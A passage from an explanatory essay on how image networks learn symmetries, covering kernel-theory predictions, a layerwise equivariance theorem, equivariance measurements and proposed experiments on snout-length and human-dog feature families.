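The smallest example has two digits, each shown upright and upside down, making four images. Let *s* be the similarity between images of different digits, and *t* the similarity between the two orientations of one digit. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2*s* + *t*, 1 − *t* (twice) and 1 − 2*s* + *t*, and the last is λ_N.

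| Digits | *s* | *t* | Eigenvalues | Error | Prediction if the true label is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look alike | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| Look different | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7, 0.5, 0.5, 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In the top row, the missing image resembles the wrong digit more than it resembles its own upside-down copy, so it gets the wrong label. The other digit appears in both orientations, but this doesn't correct the prediction. In the bottom row, the missing image is closer to its own copy, so the prediction is right.

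In general, the error is small if the classes are far apart or if the angles are closely spaced. The network then fills in a missing angle from its neighbours, as it might any small gap in its data. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for extending a symmetry from the classes that show it in full to the others. The exception is a symmetry built into the architecture. For example, a convolutional network that averages each feature map over all positions responds identically to every shifted copy of a digit, so its error is zero, as the formula predicts.

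The formula makes strong assumptions. Besides infinite width and a fixed kernel, it requires a cycle of transformations, one missing image and two classes that alternate evenly. An appendix extends the result to any finite group. Real digits don't alternate evenly, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of the similarity table to fit the formula. It still predicted the errors of most of the networks they tried, including fully connected ones of ordinary width. It was less accurate for the convolutional network with averaging when the digits were rotated.

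The fixed kernel is the assumption most likely to fail. Real networks learn features, so images that look unrelated at the start of training can become similar later. Perin and Deny acknowledge that this might let some networks learn symmetries, perhaps on larger collections such as ImageNet. Feature learning could also explain why Speicher and colleagues found invariance on new objects. However, Perin and Deny cite a 2025 experiment by Ollikka and colleagues in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than leading image networks and most vision-language models did. This is weak evidence about transfer between categories, since the experiment doesn't establish which poses of which objects the models had trained on, and newer models may do better.

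Perin and Deny's theory doesn't cover changes in snout length or category swaps. They define a symmetry as a transformation that leaves the object's class unchanged. Swapping a dog for a human changes the class, and lengthening a snout enough may change the breed. Changes in snout length also fall outside the theory because they don't form a cycle. Perin and Deny leave transformations of the scene, such as turning an object in depth, to later work, but they expect the same networks to fail on these too.

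### From the whole network to its layers

The kernel theory leaves open what must be true inside a network that has become equivariant as a whole. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* proves that, under certain conditions, one can choose weights that make every layer of such a network equivariant without changing its output. This holds however the network became equivariant.

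A picture with two pixels, *p* and *q*, shows the idea. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and adds up their activations:

*f*(*p*, *q*) = tanh(2*p* + *q*) + tanh(*p* + 2*q*)

Here tanh is a smooth function that keeps each activation between −1 and 1. Mirroring the picture swaps *p* and *q* and leaves the output unchanged. Swapping the two weights inside each neuron has the same effect as mirroring the picture, so the swapped weights compute the same function as the original ones.

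The key assumption is identifiability, which means that two sets of weights can compute the same function only if they are related in one of a few known ways. For tanh networks, those ways are reordering the neurons in a layer and reversing their signs, with the next layer adjusted to compensate. Exchanging the weights inside each neuron must therefore be equivalent to one of these changes, which here is exchanging the two neurons. So mirroring the picture exchanges the two activations, and the hidden layer is equivariant. The general proof applies the same reasoning to every layer.

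If an identifiable network is equivariant as a whole, its parts must be equivariant too, apart from neurons that have no effect. This theorem gives a good explanation of why mirrored or rotated copies of features appear in networks that nobody designed to contain them. It does not determine which rule each layer follows, so a layer could contain pairs of mirrored features or features that are each symmetric.

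Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for treating mirrored images inconsistently behaved roughly as expected. With tanh activations, the first layer contained symmetric filters and mirrored pairs of filters, some with reversed signs. In a network with eight attention heads (parallel units that weigh different parts of the image), two heads swapped roles when the image was mirrored.

Identifiability remains unproven for deep networks that set negative totals to zero, as InceptionV1 does. One obstacle is the identity

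max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x*

Some activation functions, including the smooth function GELU, let two neurons with opposite weights pass a value to the next layer unchanged. The network can then be equivariant without reordering any neurons at that step. When the researchers replaced tanh with GELU, the network trained to reproduce its input had many such opposite pairs. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers.

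The theorem does not apply to changes in body shape or category swaps. It requires a group that acts on every input by a linear rule, such as moving pixels, and these changes have no such group. It also requires the output to change by a fixed rule. In a classifier, a longer snout would have to change the scores for all the breeds by the same rule for every dog. The theorem therefore provides no evidence either way about the snout and human-dog features.

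### What makes the middle layers more equivariant?

The theorem applies to exact equivariance, which ordinary networks don't reach. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured how close different networks come. They transformed an image and, for each feature, looked for the best match among the transformed maps of the original image:

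score(*c*) = max over *c*′ of corr[*f*(*g*·*x*)_c , *g*·*f*(*x*)_c′]

Here *c* and *c*′ are features in the same layer. Because *c*′ can differ from *c*, the measure also counts cases where activity moves from one detector to another, as it does between curve detectors.

Data augmentation raised the scores, consistent with its effect on CKALE. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, random crops and RandAugment (a mixture of standard alterations) both increased equivariance to translation from the middle layers onward. Left-right flips had no clear effect on translation equivariance, which is unsurprising because they don't shift the image.

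Reducing a network's capacity also helped. Bruintjes and colleagues trained networks with one, two, four and eight times a basic width, and the narrower ones were more equivariant to translation in their middle layers, although all were about equally invariant at the end. The measure itself is unlikely to have produced this result, because a wide layer offers more candidates for the best match, which should favour wide networks. The researchers attribute the result to small networks having to represent images more efficiently, which they can do by reusing features.

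Convolutional networks were more equivariant in their early and middle layers than a vision transformer and another network without ordinary convolutions. This held for rotation as well as translation, even though convolution doesn't build in equivariance to rotation. The networks differed in other ways too, so convolution may not be the only cause. After the final pooling step, the vision transformer was the most equivariant to rotation.

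Researchers trained a small convolutional network on upright digits, on digits in four orientations with their usual labels, and on the same rotated digits with a separate label for each orientation. Equivariance to rotation was about the same in the early and middle layers in all three cases, and differed only in the last layers. This is probably because upright digits already contain strokes in many directions, so a network needs rotated stroke detectors anyway.

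This fits the experiment on mirrored house numbers, in which the labels strongly affected how a network responded to mirrored views of a face. That experiment measured the effect after the maps had been combined, while early features may depend more on what the images contain. Bruintjes and colleagues also cite work on how data matters for translation invariance, including a 2021 paper by Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos subtitled "invariance stems from variations in data".

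Perin and Deny cite proofs by Gerken and Kessel and by Nordenfors and Flinth that training on augmented data makes ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) equivariant, even on images outside the training set. But the proofs require the training set to include every transformed version of each image.

### Where would pairs of snouts come from?

Random cropping encourages a network to become less sensitive to position by giving it two versions of one photograph with the same label. InceptionV1's training has no equivalent for snout length. The closest substitute is the natural variety of dogs, but dogs with very different snouts usually belong to different breeds and so have different labels. Training on breeds therefore encourages a network to become more sensitive to snout length.

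Another experiment by Speicher and colleagues shows how strongly labels can affect what information a network keeps. They pasted small pictures of ten objects onto CIFAR-10 photographs at random and trained a network to name the category of the photograph. When they then trained a new last layer to name the pasted object, its accuracy was only 15%, close to guessing. A network trained on the photographs without pasted objects reached 56%. The first network had apparently learned to discard the objects because they didn't help predict the labels. Snout length helps predict ImageNet labels, so a network trained on ImageNet should keep it. That would explain separate short-snout and long-snout detectors, but it doesn't require their activations to change by the same rule in every breed.

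Limited capacity could lead a network to learn a shared rule. Eyes, ears and fur look similar in many breeds, so it is efficient to detect them once and use the result in several head detectors. The detectors for short-snouted and long-snouted heads would then have similar weights from those features, which is part of what weight symmetry requires. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same network at several widths. If it is right, the narrower networks should have more regular snout families.

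The digit result suggests that a family might not need pairs. If upright strokes are enough to produce rotated detectors, photographs of dogs with many different snouts might be enough to produce a range of snout detectors. The comparison is imperfect because one digit can contain strokes in several directions, while a dog has only one snout. Human and dog versions of a feature could likewise develop from parts the two species share, but training does not directly reward a network for matching a particular dog feature with a particular human one.

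A useful experiment would supply the pairs deliberately. A researcher could take the rendered dogs from the proposed snout experiment and train a network to name the breed regardless of snout length. Some breeds would appear with all five snout lengths, and the others only with their natural length. The researcher would then test whether the network recognises the second group when their snouts change. The number of breeds shown with all five lengths could increase while the total number of images stayed the same, as in Madan and colleagues' grids.

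The kernel theory suggests that a network could recognise a slightly longer snout just because the picture looks much like one from its training, so the test should include large changes. It also needs a comparison network trained on every breed at its natural snout length only. If training on the full range of lengths for some breeds improved accuracy on the others, and the improvement grew with the number of such breeds, the network would have learned something about snouts that applies across breeds. That would show what training with the right variety can produce, though InceptionV1 never had such training.

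A similar grid could test whether what a network learns about poses in dogs carries over to humans. Suppose a network learns to name poses from pictures of dogs sitting, standing and lying down, but of humans only sitting and standing. If it then recognises a human lying down, it must have learned something about lying down that applies to both. Madan and colleagues' results suggest that this would work best with pose neurons that respond the same way to both species, and so are invariant to swapping a dog for a human. However, Olah and colleagues described separate human and dog versions of one feature, so the experimenter would still have to look inside the network to tell which it had learned.
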